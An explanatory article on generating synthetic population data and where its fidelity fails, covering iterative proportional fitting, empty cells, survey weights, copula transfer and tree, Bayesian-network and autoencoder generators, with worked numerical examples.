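# Generating synthetic data that represents a population, and where its fidelity fails

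## What it means for synthetic people to represent a population

Synthetic population data consists of records of people who do not exist. These may be census entries, hospital records, commuting records or survey answers. Researchers produce them to stand in for a real group of people, the target population, which must have a stated place and date, such as the adults living in Norway on 1 January 2026. The records as a whole need to match the target population in how many people of each kind there are, but no single record needs to match a real person.

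The records come from a generator, which is any fitted model that can produce artificial records. It can be a table of probabilities, a neural network trained on individual records, or a large language model told to answer as a 60-year-old farmer. Definitions of "synthetic data" vary. *Synthetic Data Terminology in Official Statistics* (Turner, Stoel and de Wolf, 2026), a paper from Statistics Netherlands, reserves the term for records from a model estimated on real individual records, and calls records built from summary figures "simulated". *Practical Applications of Synthetic Data Generation* (Pilgram and El Emam, 2025) allows the term for both. The wider definition includes the artificial populations that transport planners use and the respondents that language models generate, which share the problem of matching a real population.

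### Origins and uses

Statistical agencies became interested in synthetic people as a way to protect confidentiality. They want to publish microdata, files with one row per person, but a row with enough detail can identify someone even without a name. In 1993 the statistician Donald Rubin proposed publishing data on invented people instead. He had earlier developed multiple imputation, which fills each gap in a survey with several plausible values drawn from a model. *30 Years of Synthetic Data* (Drechsler and Haensch, 2024) explains that his proposal treated the answers of everyone the survey had not sampled as missing data. The agency fits a model to the real answers, uses it to fill in answers for the unsampled people, and releases several random samples of the result. It releases more than one so that analysts can see from the differences between them how uncertain the model's answers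 are.

In the same journal issue, Roderick Little proposed a milder version that keeps the people who answered and replaces only the values that are sensitive or could identify someone. Little's paper, *Statistical analysis of masked data*, treats simulating artificial records as one masking method alongside rounding, deletion and added noise. Most agencies have followed Little, as Totty and Watson note in *Statistical Disclosure Limitation and Total Survey Error* (2024). In 1997 the US Federal Reserve Board began replacing monetary values that posed a disclosure risk in its Survey of Consumer Finances. Ten years later the Census Bureau released a file of survey responses linked to tax and social security records, in which almost all of the more than 600 variables were synthetic. The more of a file an agency synthesises, the more the data depend on the model. As Reiter points out in *Synthetic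 Data*, the data won't contain a relationship that the model leaves out.

Transport modellers needed artificial people because simulating traffic household by household requires a full list of households with ages, incomes and cars. Census offices don't release such a list, but they do publish totals for each district and a small anonymised sample of complete records. In the 1990s modellers began to expand these samples to match the totals, mostly by iterative proportional fitting, which rescales the sample to one set of totals after another.

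Both uses are still current. Swiss planners keep a synthetic population for traffic forecasts, and epidemiologists build similar ones to follow an infection through homes, schools and workplaces. Hospitals and statistical offices release synthetic files where they cannot release real ones. A newer use is the silicon sample, in which a language model answers survey questions in place of people. *Characterizing the Ability of LLMs to Recapitulate Americans' Distributional Responses* cites the rising cost of polls, growing non-response and the declining reach of surveys into key demographic groups as reasons for interest in this approach. Developers of AI systems also use synthetic people as test cases, and as training data where real records are scarce.

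### Marginals and the joint distribution

An attribute is a recorded property of a person, such as age band or employment status. A cell is one combination of attribute values, such as a woman over 65 who rents and has no car. The joint distribution gives the share of the population in each cell. A marginal gives the distribution of one attribute, or of a few together, ignoring the rest.

The number of cells grows quickly as attributes are combined. Two sexes, ten age bands, five ethnic groups, three kinds of housing tenure, four employment states and twelve regions make 14,400 cells, while the six single-attribute marginals together contain 36 numbers. Because census offices publish such marginals freely, people may check synthetic data only against them, even though matching the marginals doesn't ensure that the cell counts are right.

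A small example shows why that is not enough. Suppose that in a population of 100 people, 20 belong to a minority, 30 are unemployed, and 15 are both. A generator that draws the two attributes independently makes 20% × 30% = 6% of people both, which is 6 people instead of 15.

| | Truth: unemployed | Truth: not unemployed | Generator: unemployed | Generator: not unemployed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
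| Minority | 15 | 5 | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Majority | 15 | 65 | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The synthetic population matches both marginals exactly, but minority unemployment is 30% instead of 75% and majority unemployment is 30% instead of about 19%, so the gap between the groups has disappeared. Eighteen of the 100 synthetic people are in the wrong cell, and checking one attribute at a time would not reveal any of these errors.

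The marginals hardly constrain the minority unemployment rate. With 20 minority members and 30 unemployed people, anywhere from 0 to 20 people could be in both groups, so the rate could be anything from 0% to 100% with every total still correct. The gap appears only in the joint distribution. Turner and colleagues rightly treat the independent case as trivial, because anyone who models each column separately should expect to lose the correlations. Partial failure is harder to spot. A generator that captured half of the association would put 10 or 11 people in both groups, giving a minority unemployment rate a little above 50%, which is believable but badly wrong.

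### Where error enters

Researchers don't observe the joint distribution of a target population directly, so they use a reference distribution in its place, taken from data such as a census table or a large survey. Fidelity is how closely the synthetic distribution matches this reference. High fidelity doesn't guarantee a close match to the population itself, because the reference has its own errors.

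The path from population to synthetic data runs through a sample of people, the answers recorded for them, and the generator fitted to those answers. Let $\theta$ be some quantity of interest in the target population, say minority unemployment. Write $\theta_S$ for its true value among the sampled people, $\theta_R$ for its value in their recorded answers, $\theta_G$ for its value under the generator and $\theta_D$ for its value in the synthetic data. Then the total error splits into four links:

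$$\theta_D-\theta=(\theta_S-\theta)+(\theta_R-\theta_S)+(\theta_G-\theta_R)+(\theta_D-\theta_G)$$

The first term is selection. Chance partly determines who lands in a sample, and some people refuse to take part. The list from which the agency samples may also omit people who belong to the population or include people who do not, which *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (2024) defines as coverage error. In work on generators, coverage instead means the share of the population's variety that the synthetic data reproduces. Many surveys also deliberately sample some groups more heavily and correct for it with weights. A generator fitted to the raw rows would then reproduce the sample rather than the population. To avoid this, Mathur, Si and Reiter use the weights to build artificial full populations, draw simple random samples from them, and fit the generator to those samples.

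Recording adds error when people misremember, misreport or skip a question. Fitting adds error when the model is too simple for the data, as in the example of the 100 people, or when its makers blur it to protect privacy. The last link, drawing synthetic people from the generator, adds error by chance. If a cell has a probability of 0.1% under the generator, a synthetic file of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of containing nobody from it. A larger file reduces only this last kind of error, so a million synthetic people from a generator fitted to 1,000 interviews still carry the errors of those 1,000 interviews.

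Most evaluations compare the synthetic data with the sample behind it, so they measure only the error from fitting the model and drawing from it. Totty and Watson, of the US Census Bureau, object that this treats the original survey as the truth. They linked the American Community Survey to administrative and proprietary records, took those records as the true values, and synthesised the survey variables with decision trees. They then measured each kind of error for a set of averages (incomes, home values, property taxes, birth year) and for the sizes of groups by race, Hispanic status and citizenship. The average absolute error, as a percentage of the true value, was 12.14% from coverage, 7.64% from measurement, 3.17% from synthesis and 1.67% from unanswered questions.

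So the generator was far from the largest source of error. But Totty and Watson acknowledge that administrative records contain mistakes too, which their method counts as survey error. Averages and group sizes are also mostly marginals, which even the independent generator above would reproduce well. Synthesis tended to shrink the estimated differences between groups, a mild form of what happened to the 100 people, whereas measurement error tended to inflate them, partly because groups with higher incomes also overstated their incomes by larger amounts. Because these errors can offset each other, a gap in the synthetic data could be close to the true one by accident.

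The early links are much harder to inspect for a language model. Its training text is not a sample from any list of people, and nobody knows how likely a given person's views were to be included. Survey researchers have begun to adapt their error framework to language models anyway. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a version by Sen and colleagues that attributes error to the stages of designing a simulation, including choosing what to put in each invented respondent's description.

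### Representative of whom, when and in what

The hope for a sample that matches its population in every respect dates back to at least 1897, when the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer compared a sample to a small barrel and the population to a large one. If probes from every direction find the same mixture in both, he reasoned, the small barrel will do for studying the large one. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, call a match in every respect the universal representativeness ideal and explain why no sample can meet it. Nobody can check every variable, the match would also have to hold for joint distributions, and a perfect miniature would have to contain a perfect miniature of itself, and so on. A synthetic town of 1,000 people also can't match its population in every respect, because it must leave at least 13,400 of the 14,400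 cells above empty.

A claim that data is representative means little unless it specifies the population, the date and the attributes. A synthetic city built from a 2011 census may match that census perfectly and still lack everyone who has moved in since. Synthetic patients modelled on one hospital's records may not resemble patients at another. An extreme case is the set of households the World Bank generated with deep learning for an imaginary middle-income country. The households are detailed enough for teaching and software tests, but they can't be judged representative or unrepresentative because they have no target population.

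The purpose of the data also matters, because "representative" covers two aims that conflict. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) distinguishes reflection, where the data has the same proportions as the population, from coverage, where the data includes every relevant kind of person in whatever proportions. A file with 25 people in each of the example's four cells would have excellent coverage and would suit a developer who wants to know whether a benefits calculator works for everyone, but it would put unemployment at 50%. Some makers of synthetic data deliberately favor coverage. The paper cites SynthBio, a set of invented biographies that its creators made more balanced by gender and nationality than the real biographies it imitates.

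The same file can therefore be good enough for one question and useless for another. The independent generator's 100 people give the exact number of unemployed, but they would badly mislead a government deciding where to put a job programme. Some agencies state such limits when they release synthetic data. The synthetic public files for the European Union's survey of income and living conditions, for example, are offered for training and for writing analysis code while a researcher waits for access to the real data, not for drawing conclusions about Europeans.

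### Fidelity, usefulness and privacy

Usefulness for a task is different from fidelity, though people often use one as a proxy for the other. A programmer who needs to know whether a database accepts ages from 0 to 120 can use random numbers, and Turner and colleagues consider proper synthetic data an unjustifiable cost for most software testing. Conversely, high overall fidelity does not guarantee that any particular analysis will give the right result. The model that generated the data must suit the model that someone later fits to it, a requirement called congeniality. Turner and colleagues think this also applies to machine-learning generators, because their training favours simple patterns that generalise and may remove the pattern an analyst needs.

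Researchers disagree about how much this limits synthetic data in practice. Turner and colleagues conclude that it is not currently possible to make a synthetic public file fit for all purposes. Pilgram and El Emam, drawing mostly on health data, hold that a generator can capture many of the relevant patterns for typical analyses even if its makers don't know those analyses in advance. In one of their cases, a file of 90,514 COVID-19 patients from Ontario, a model for predicting deaths scored 0.945 with real records and 0.940 with synthetic ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. That is a good result, but age and date were the most important predictors in both versions, and a task that depends on a couple of strong predictors is a lenient test of a joint distribution. Someone who has only the synthetic file also cannot tell whether their own question is typical enough,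 and checking each analysis against the real records would, as Turner and colleagues remark, defeat the purpose of making the file.

Synthetic records can expose real people even when they represent the population poorly. The web article *What is Synthetic Data?* gives the example of adding ten years to the age in every real record. The resulting people are all fake and the age distribution is wrong, but anyone who knows what was changed can recover the whole original file.

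High fidelity can also create a privacy risk. Reiter gives the example of a file with four yes-or-no attributes, which has 16 cells, one for each combination of answers. Suppose exactly one real person answered no to all four, and the agency draws synthetic people using the real frequencies of the cells. If a synthetic person with four noes appears, an attacker who knows the method can conclude that someone in the confidential data has those values. The agency could prevent this by setting that cell's probability to zero, but then the synthetic population would include no one with those answers.

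## Matching a sample to known population totals

Transport modellers use iterative proportional fitting (IPF) to expand a census sample to match district totals. IPF takes the size of each age band or income group from the totals, and the relationships between attributes from the sample, which usually holds a few per cent of households from a much larger area. Survey statisticians call this method raking. It works on any weighted list of people, including personas written by a language model.

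### How the fitting works

IPF starts from a seed table, which counts the sampled people in each cell. Let $n_{ij}$ be the count in row $i$ and column $j$, and let $N_{i+}$ and $N_{+j}$ be the known row and column totals of the target population. Each round multiplies every row by the factor that brings it to its total, then does the same for every column:

$$n_{ij}\leftarrow n_{ij}\,\frac{N_{i+}}{\sum_k n_{ik}},\qquad n_{ij}\leftarrow n_{ij}\,\frac{N_{+j}}{\sum_k n_{kj}}$$

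Correcting the columns disturbs the rows, so the rounds continue until the changes become negligible.

Suppose a sample of 60 people contains 30 young people with a car, 10 young people without one, 20 old people with a car, and no old people without one. The census counts 600 young and 400 old people in the district, 700 with a car and 300 without. The first row step multiplies the young counts by 600/40 = 15 and the old counts by 400/20 = 20. This gives 850 people with a car and 150 without, so the column step multiplies the counts with a car by 700/850 and those without by 300/150 = 2.

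| | Young, car | Young, no car | Old, car | Old, no car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 30 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| After first row step | 450 | 150 | 400 | 0 |
| After first column step | 371 | 300 | 329 | 0 |
| After second row step | 332 | 268 | 400 | 0 |
| After second column step | 317 | 300 | 383 | 0 |
| Final fit | 300 | 300 | 400 | 0 |

The procedure changes the size of each group but keeps the sample's odds ratios. In a two-by-two table, the odds ratio is $n_{11}n_{22}/(n_{12}n_{21})$, which compares the odds of having a car in one group with the odds in the other. Multiplying a whole row or column by a number multiplies the numerator and denominator by that same number, so the ratio stays the same.

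This means IPF reproduces the population's table exactly when the sample has the population's odds ratios, however distorted its proportions are. The earlier population of 100 people, in which 15 were both unemployed and in the minority, has an odds ratio of 13. IPF would recover the 15 from any seed with that ratio, even if half the sample belonged to the minority. A seed with the same number in every cell has an odds ratio of 1, so IPF would turn it into the independent generator's table, with 6 people instead of 15. With more attributes, modellers can also fit to published cross-tabulations, such as age by car ownership. The association between those two attributes then comes from the census, and the sample is used only for what the published tables don't determine.

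W. Edwards Deming and Frederick Stephan proposed IPF in 1940 for adjusting census tables, three years after an engineer had used the same procedure for telephone traffic. Fienberg's *An Iterative Procedure for Estimation in Contingency Tables* (1970) gave a geometric proof that it converges. IPF minimises the relative entropy $\sum \hat N_{ij}\log(\hat N_{ij}/n_{ij})$, where $\hat N_{ij}$ is the fitted count, although Deming and Stephan thought it minimised a sum of squared differences from the sample. Other measures of closeness give different tables. Little and Wu's *Models for Contingency Tables with Known Margins* (1991) compared IPF with three alternatives, including least squares. Keeping the sample's odds ratios, as IPF does, is therefore an assumption about how the sample differs from the population, and the totals can't be used to confirm that assumption.

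### From one sample to many districts

Beckman, Baggerly and McKay (1996), in *Creating synthetic baseline populations*, made IPF the standard tool for generating synthetic populations in transport. They took summary tables from the 1990 US census for small areas (census tracts and the block groups within them) and used the census's public sample of full records as the seed. They used IPF to estimate the proportion of households in each cell, then drew households from the sample in those proportions. Each drawn household keeps all its other recorded attributes, including those for which the area has no totals.

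The method was tested on artificial tracts assembled from sample records. Its estimates of the joint distribution of household size and number of vehicles did not differ substantially from the true values. This was a lenient test for rare households, because a tract assembled from sample records is unlikely to contain a kind of household that the sample lacks.

The sample areas have at least 100,000 inhabitants, so fitting one district at a time assumes that attributes are associated in the same way throughout the area. Beckman and colleagues also had a version that fits all the districts together and makes them add up to the area's overall pattern, but it needs a far larger table, with a layer for each district. Pritchard and Miller, in *Advances in Population Synthesis*, avoided storing that table by keeping a list of the sample records, each with a weight for every district. For ten attributes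 of families in Toronto's 731 zones, this cut the memory needed from 38,369 megabytes to 27. The list gives the same result as the table because IPF never puts anyone in a cell that is empty in the sample.

### The empty cell

That property can cause large errors. Suppose the district in the example actually has 400 young people with cars and 200 without, and 300 old people with cars and 100 without. The fit of 300, 300, 400 and 0 has the same totals, but every cell is wrong by 100 people. IPF couldn't change the zero by multiplying it, so it had to make all 300 people without cars young, and the totals determined the other cells. A planner using this population to design bus routes would find no old people who depend on the bus.

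A random sample of 60 from that district would miss a group of this size only about once in 560 tries. But the seed usually comes from a wider area, where the group may be rarer, and real tables have hundreds or thousands of cells, so some empty cells are almost inevitable. IPF treats them all the same way, whether they are structural zeros (combinations that cannot exist, such as a girl under ten with a child of her own) or sampling zeros (combinations that exist in the population but happen to be missing from the sample).

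Sometimes the empty cells make the totals impossible to match. If the district had 800 old people but only 700 car owners, the seed would force all 800 to have cars, and the procedure would never converge. The modeller would notice that failure, but in the original example IPF converges and every check against the totals succeeds.

In *Population Synthesis for Microsimulating Travel Behavior*, Guo and Bhat discuss three remedies. Modellers can stop after a fixed number of rounds, merge categories until fewer cells are empty, or put a small number such as 0.01 in each empty cell. Stopping early leaves the cells empty, and merging loses detail. The small number introduces an arbitrary bias, because the sample and the totals give no basis for choosing it. In the example, putting 0.01 in the empty cell produces a fit with less than one old person without a car. Using 1 produces 41, and reaching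 the true 100 would take about 4.4.

Ye, Konduri and colleagues (2009), in *A Methodology to Match Distributions of Both Household and Person Attributes*, take the missing probability from the sample for the whole region, so the value at least comes from data. They cap it at one household's share of the local sample, reasoning that a group absent from 5,000 local households is probably rarer there than in the region. *A Simulation of Ageing and Care Accessibility in Italian Inner Areas* (2025) is stricter. It allows no such seeds and requires every constrained combination to appear at least once in the sample. Machine-learning generators can fill some of these cells on their own, but they also produce combinations that don't exist.

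### Households, persons and fractions

A district has one set of totals for households, such as their size and income, and another for people, such as age and sex. IPF can't fit both in one table because they count different units. Guo and Bhat point out that modellers had therefore matched only the household totals and accepted whatever people came with the households, so even the balance of men and women could be wrong.

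Iterative proportional updating, the method of Ye and colleagues, gives each sample household a weight and adjusts the weights to match one total at a time. Their worked example has eight sample households with 23 members. Three households are of the first type, and the district should have 35 of that type, so each of the three gets a weight of 35/3 = 11.67. The district should have 65 of the second type, so each of the other five gets 65/5 = 13. These weights would produce 111.67 people of the first person type, but the district has 91, so the method multiplies the weight of every household containing such a person by 0.81. It then adjusts the weights for the other two person types and repeats the cycle. The average relative error over all the totals falls from 91% to 9.5% after one cycle and to 1% after about 80 cycles. Households of the same type end up with different weights, depending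 on who lives in them.

Sometimes no set of weights can match both the household and person totals. Suppose the sample has two households of one type, only the second includes a student, and the district has four such households and three students. The weights must be 1 and 3. If the district had five students instead, the second weight would have to be 5 and the first −1, but weights can't be negative. In such cases, Ye and colleagues match the household totals and accept an error in the person totals. This happened in one of the two Arizona block groups for which they report results, where the average error stopped at 4.1%, compared with 0.06% in the other. *Maximum Entropy Relaxation of Multi-Way Cardinality Constraints for Synthetic Population Generation* (2026) cautions that such extensions of IPF have no general guarantee of converging when constraints overlap. Other approaches include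 a hierarchical version of IPF and, in *A Deep Generative Framework for Joint Households and Individuals Population Synthesis* (2024), neural networks.

The fitted weights are also fractions, while a traffic simulation needs whole people. Simple rounding removes rare groups. If each of 100 districts should have 0.3 households of some kind, the region should have 30, but rounding leaves none. In the two Arizona block groups, rounding produced 615 households instead of 627 in one and 456 instead of 462 in the other. Ye and colleagues added the missing households to the cells that had lost the most.

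Drawing cells at random with the fitted proportions as probabilities avoids this bias, as Pritchard and Miller explain, but the totals then match only approximately. *Spatial microsimulation in R*, a tutorial, mentions a compromise called "truncate, replicate, sample". A record with a weight of 2.3 is included twice, and the remaining 0.3 determines its chance of being drawn again to fill one of the places left. Modellers can also avoid fractions by searching directly for a set of whole households that fits the totals. Pritchard and Miller object that this search makes no effort to preserve the associations in the sample.

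### Survey weights

Survey weights correct for uneven recruitment using each person's chance of selection. If person $i$ was selected with probability $\pi_i$, their weight is $w_i=1/\pi_i$, roughly the number of people in the population they represent. The weighted average $\sum w_iy_i/\sum w_i$ then estimates the population's average of an attribute $y$. IPF corrects the resulting imbalance in the sample for any attribute whose totals it fits. A generator trained on the raw records isn't fitted to any totals, so the imbalance remains.

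Mathur and colleagues used a simulation to measure the error caused by ignoring survey weights. They treated 3,252,599 records from the American Community Survey as a complete population and assigned an invented trait to 76.5% of the people in it. They then repeatedly drew samples of 500 in which people with the trait were more likely to appear. Synthetic data that ignored the weights overstated the share by around 16%, to about 89%, and its 95% confidence intervals almost never contained the true value. Their own method, which uses the weights to build artificial populations, had errors of around 1% or less.

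A more direct method builds the weights into training. Fitting a model normally means choosing the parameters $\theta$ that maximise $\sum_i\log p(y_i\mid\theta)$, the log-probability of the records. The weighted version, called a pseudo-likelihood, maximises $\sum_i w_i\log p(y_i\mid\theta)$, so a person with a weight of 500 counts as much as 500 people with a weight of 1. *Synthetic Microdata for Establishment Surveys Under Informative Sampling* (2019) uses this method for business surveys. In the simulation by Mathur and colleagues, the method also removed the bias, but it could severely understate the uncertainty. *Private Tabular Survey Data Products through Synthetic Microdata Generation* (2021) points out that weighting also makes privacy harder to protect, because a heavily weighted person has more influence on the output and hiding that person takes more noise.

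Some agencies might prefer to generate a weight for each synthetic person, as if it were another attribute, and leave the correction to the analyst. Mathur and colleagues find no theoretical basis for expecting this approach to give accurate results.

A generator trained without survey weights learns to match the unweighted records, so evaluating it against those records hides the mistake. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) makes a similar point about language models, that comparing their survey answers with unweighted human answers tests how well they match the people who responded, not the population. In *Survey-aware Machine Learning*, Oh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained two models to predict diabetes, one with weights and one without, using a US health survey that recruits extra older adults. Both models scored 0.782 on unweighted test records,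 where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. On weighted records, the model trained with weights scored 0.830 and the other scored 0.809, though the confidence intervals overlap.

### Borrowing the dependence from another region

Some places have totals but no sample at all. Jutras-Dubé, Al-Khasawneh and colleagues (2023), in *Copula-based transferable models for synthetic population generation*, take the dependence between attributes from a region that has a sample and the marginals from the place that doesn't. A copula is a joint distribution of ranks, in which each attribute is a position between 0 and 1 instead of a value. Sklar's theorem guarantees that any joint distribution $H$ splits into its marginals $F_1,\dots,F_d$ and a copula $C$:

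$$H(x_1,\dots,x_d)=C\big(F_1(x_1),\dots,F_d(x_d)\big)$$

The method converts every value in the source region to its rank, trains a generator on the ranks, draws artificial people from it, and converts their ranks back to values using the target region's marginal distributions. An artificial person at the 90th percentile for age and the 20th for income gets the age and income at those percentiles in the target region. Statisticians also use copulas to generate data within a single population, but this method uses one to replace the source's marginals with the target's.

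The study used nine attributes from the American Community Survey for Maryland, including age, race, employment and household income. It treated the survey as the whole population, so the synthetic data could be checked against the target's real records. The generator was a Bayesian network, which models each attribute as depending on a few others. The error is $\sqrt{M\sum(\pi-\hat\pi)^2}$, where $M$ is the number of cells and $\pi$ and $\hat\pi$ are a cell's shares in the reference and synthetic data, so 0 is a perfect match. The table gives this error for single attributes and for combinations of five. "Area" means a census area of at least 100,000 people.

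| Transfer | Attributes | Independent draws | IPF | Network alone | Network with copula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| County to county | 1 | 0.328 | 0.058 | 0.324 | 0.021 |
| County to county | 5 | 7.06 | 6.28 | 5.79 | 4.53 |
| Area to area | 1 | 0.608 | 0.245 | 0.602 | 0.029 |
| Area to area | 5 | 7.96 | 9.22 | 7.58 | 6.98 |
| County to area within it | 1 | 0.344 | 0.702 | 0.333 | 0.035 |
| County to area within it | 5 | 5.95 | 13.44 | 5.43 | 4.53 |

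The copula version has the lowest error in every row, but most of its improvement is in the marginals, which come from the target. In the transfer from a county to an area within it, the copula cut the network's error by about 90% for single attributes and by 17% for combinations of five. The independent draws used the source's marginals rather than the target's, so the study doesn't show how much better the borrowed dependence is than no dependence.

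IPF's error of 0.702 was also suspiciously high. IPF was given the target's marginals too, and a converged fit would match them almost exactly, so the error suggests that it failed to converge. Empty cells are a more likely cause than the small samples that Jutras-Dubé and colleagues blame. This transfer had 36,954 training records, far more than the roughly 6,400 in each of the other two, but its nine attributes, including age with 100 separate values, make about 51 million cells.

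The method assumes that the two regions share a copula, so it fails where their attributes are related differently. Suppose that in a suburb of 1,000 people, 500 have high incomes, 500 have cars, and 350 have both. A city district has the same totals, but good public transport means that income makes no difference to car ownership, so only 250 people have both. The method would estimate 350 for the district too, and all four combinations of income and car ownership would be off by 100 people even though every total was correct. The assumption is also less precise for categories than for continuous values, because a few categories determine the copula at only a few points. Jutras-Dubé and colleagues fill in the rest by drawing straight lines between those points. They also have to put unordered categories such as race in an arbitrary order, though 100 random reorderings barely changed the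 error.

Totals for the target are not enough to test the assumption. In the study's last experiment, Jutras-Dubé and colleagues transferred a model to a single census tract, the kind of place the method is intended for. Detailed records for the tract were not available, so they could compare only the marginals, which the method matches by design.

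## Learning the joint distribution from individual records

A researcher who has complete records from the target population can estimate the associations between attributes directly from them. But there are far fewer records than cells, so a generator that only counted the people in each cell could only repeat its training sample. Every family of generators therefore adds an assumption that lets it estimate one cell's share from people in other cells, and the families differ mainly in that assumption. The vector $x=(x_1,\dots,x_d)$ denotes one person's attributes, and $p(x)$ denotes their joint distribution.

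### Why records of people are hard to model

Many neural generators began as image generators, and in an image every number is the brightness of a pixel. A person's record mixes numbers such as income with categories such as job, which have no natural order. The numbers are often very unevenly distributed. For example, many people have no income, pensioners receive similar amounts, and a few people earn millions. If the highest income in a file is 5 million, the usual scaling to a range from 0 to 1 puts everyone who earns less than 50,000 below 0.01.

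Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues (2019) introduced the widely used generator CTGAN in *Modeling Tabular Data using Conditional GAN*. They found more than one peak in 57 of the 123 numerical columns in their eight real datasets. They also found that a single category covers over 90% of the rows in 636 of the 1,048 categorical columns, but 928 of the 1,048 are pixels from images of handwritten digits. Rare categories are still a problem in population data, because a generator that never produces a group making up 0.5% of people can score almost as well on most overall measures as one that does.

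Records of people must also satisfy rules. A four-year-old has no driving licence, and a household with two members has two sets of personal details. A generator that learns such a rule only as a strong tendency will sometimes produce records that break it.

### Sequential decision trees

The product rule of probability splits any joint distribution into a chain of simpler ones:

$$p(x)=p(x_1)\prod_{j=2}^{d}p(x_j\mid x_1,\dots,x_{j-1})$$

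This is true of every distribution, so a method makes assumptions only when it estimates the separate terms. Nowok, Raab and Dibben (2016) describe *synthpop*, a software package that by default uses decision trees to estimate them. They wrote it so that researchers could develop an analysis on a synthetic version of confidential British census records before having it run on the real ones.

The package draws the first attribute at random from the real values. For each later attribute it grows a tree, which repeatedly splits the real people by their earlier attributes until the people in each final group, or leaf, have fairly similar values of the new one. Suppose a synthetic person is so far a 43-year-old manual worker and needs an income. The program follows the splits to the matching leaf, perhaps manual workers aged 35 to 50, picks a real person from it at random and copies that person's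 income. If $L(x)$ is the set of real people in the leaf, the probability of drawing the value $y$ is

$$\tilde p(y\mid x)=\frac{\#\{i\in L(x):y_i=y\}}{\#L(x)}$$

The method assumes that people in the same leaf are interchangeable with respect to the new attribute. Because it copies real values, it reproduces spikes and long tails without special preparation.

Chapelle and Sedki (2026), in *Sequential versus fully conditional specification for tree-based synthesis of health data*, prove that a tree also preserves the marginal of the attribute it predicts, wherever it splits. Each leaf contributes its own mix of values in proportion to its size, and together the leaves make up the whole sample. The proof requires the earlier attributes to have the same joint distribution as in the sample. This holds for the second attribute in the chain, but from the third onwards the tree works from combinations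 that are themselves synthetic, so the match is only approximate.

The main setting is the minimum number of people in a leaf. Leaves of one person reproduce the sample's quirks, while a tree with a single leaf draws the attribute independently of all the others. *A goodness of fit approach to select the optimal visit sequence* (2026) uses a minimum of 50 people as a compromise. The order of the attributes also matters, and ten attributes have 3,628,800 possible orders. Chapelle and Sedki tested an alternative that repeatedly predicts each attribute from all the others, which avoids choosing a single factorisation. It took more computing, and neither approach was generally better.

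### Bayesian networks and low-order marginals

A Bayesian network shortens the chain by letting each attribute depend directly on only a few others, its parents:

$$p(x)=\prod_{j=1}^{d}p(x_j\mid \text{parents of }x_j)$$

To fit the network, a program first chooses each variable's parents and then counts records in the sample. For categorical variables, each term is a table of frequencies, and modellers usually sort numerical variables into bands first. The program chooses the parents by searching for the network with the highest score, such as $\log L-\tfrac{k}{2}\log n$, where $L$ is the probability of the sample under the network, $k$ is the number of free probabilities in its tables and $n$ is the number of records. Subtracting $\tfrac{k}{2}\log n$ means that adding a link lowers the score if it improves the fit only slightly. *Hill climbing*, the search used in *The Fragility Of Synthetic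 Populations Over Time* (2026), changes one link at a time and keeps the changes that raise the score.

Suppose the network factors the joint distribution of age, job, income and car as $p(\text{age})\,p(\text{job}\mid\text{age})\,p(\text{income}\mid\text{age, job})\,p(\text{car}\mid\text{income})$. To draw a person, the program takes a random number between 0 and 1 for each attribute and finds where it falls among the cumulative probabilities.

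| Attribute | Probabilities | Random number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | under 35: 30%; 35–64: 50%; 65 or over: 20% | 0.41 | 35–64 |
| Job, for ages 35–64 | office: 45%; manual: 35%; none: 20% | 0.52 | manual |
| Income, for manual workers aged 35–64 | under 25,000: 40%; 25,000–40,000: 50%; higher: 10% | 0.73 | 25,000–40,000 |
| Car, for incomes of 25,000–40,000 | yes: 80%; no: 20% | 0.15 | yes |

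The probability of this person is 0.50 × 0.35 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 7%, so a synthetic file of 1,000 people should contain about 70 like them.

The network has no link from job to car, so job makes no difference to car ownership in the synthetic data among people with the same income. Suppose the middle income band has equal numbers of manual and office workers, and 90% of the manual workers and 70% of the office workers have a car. The network would give both groups an ownership rate of 80%.

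None of its tables combines more than three attributes, so the network is built entirely from low-order marginals. The simplest version is a tree, which allows one parent per attribute and needs only tables of pairs. Undirected models multiply one factor for each chosen marginal, $p(x)\propto\prod_C\psi_C(x_C)$, where $C$ is a small set of attributes, and adjust the factors until the marginals match. IPF finds this distribution if it starts from a seed with the same number in every cell. Many privacy-preserving generators work from low-order marginals so they can add noise to a limited number of tables.

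### Gaussian copulas

The copula method tested on Maryland took its ranks from a Bayesian network. The more common Gaussian copula describes the dependence with a table of correlations. It turns each rank $u_j=F_j(x_j)$ into a normal score $z_j=\Phi^{-1}(u_j)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Fitting consists of estimating the correlation matrix $R$ of these scores. To draw a person, the program reverses the steps:

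$$z\sim\mathcal N(0,R),\qquad x_j=F_j^{-1}\big(\Phi(z_j)\big)$$

Ten attributes have only 45 correlations, so a few hundred records may be enough to estimate them. But one number per pair can describe only a relationship that keeps the same direction. If income rises until age 50 and then falls by as much, the correlation can be zero, and the copula will draw age and income independently. The copula also can't represent an association between two attributes that changes with a third, such as income affecting car ownership in the suburbs but not in the city.

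### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) assumes that a short list of hidden numbers, $z$, accounts for all the associations between attributes. One neural network, the encoder, converts a real record into a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each hidden number. A second network, the decoder, converts a random draw from that distribution back into probabilities for every attribute. Training minimises

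$$\mathcal L=-\mathbb E_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big]+\beta\cdot\tfrac12\sum_k\big(\mu_k^2+\sigma_k^2-1-\log\sigma_k^2\big)$$

averaged over the real records. The first term is the error in reconstructing the record. The second keeps the hidden numbers close to a standard normal distribution, and the standard VAE sets $\beta=1$. After training, the program discards the encoder, draws $z$ from the standard normal distribution and runs the decoder.

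*Scalable Population Synthesis with Deep Generative Modeling* (Borysov, Rich and Pereira, 2018) applied a variational autoencoder (VAE) to a Danish travel survey with 47 attributes. Each category had its own 0-or-1 entry, making 357 numbers per person, which the encoder compressed to 25. A point between two real people in this compressed space decodes to a mixture of their attributes, so the model can produce people who are not in the sample. TVAE, which Xu and colleagues introduced along with CTGAN, adapts the VAE to tables with both numerical and categorical columns.

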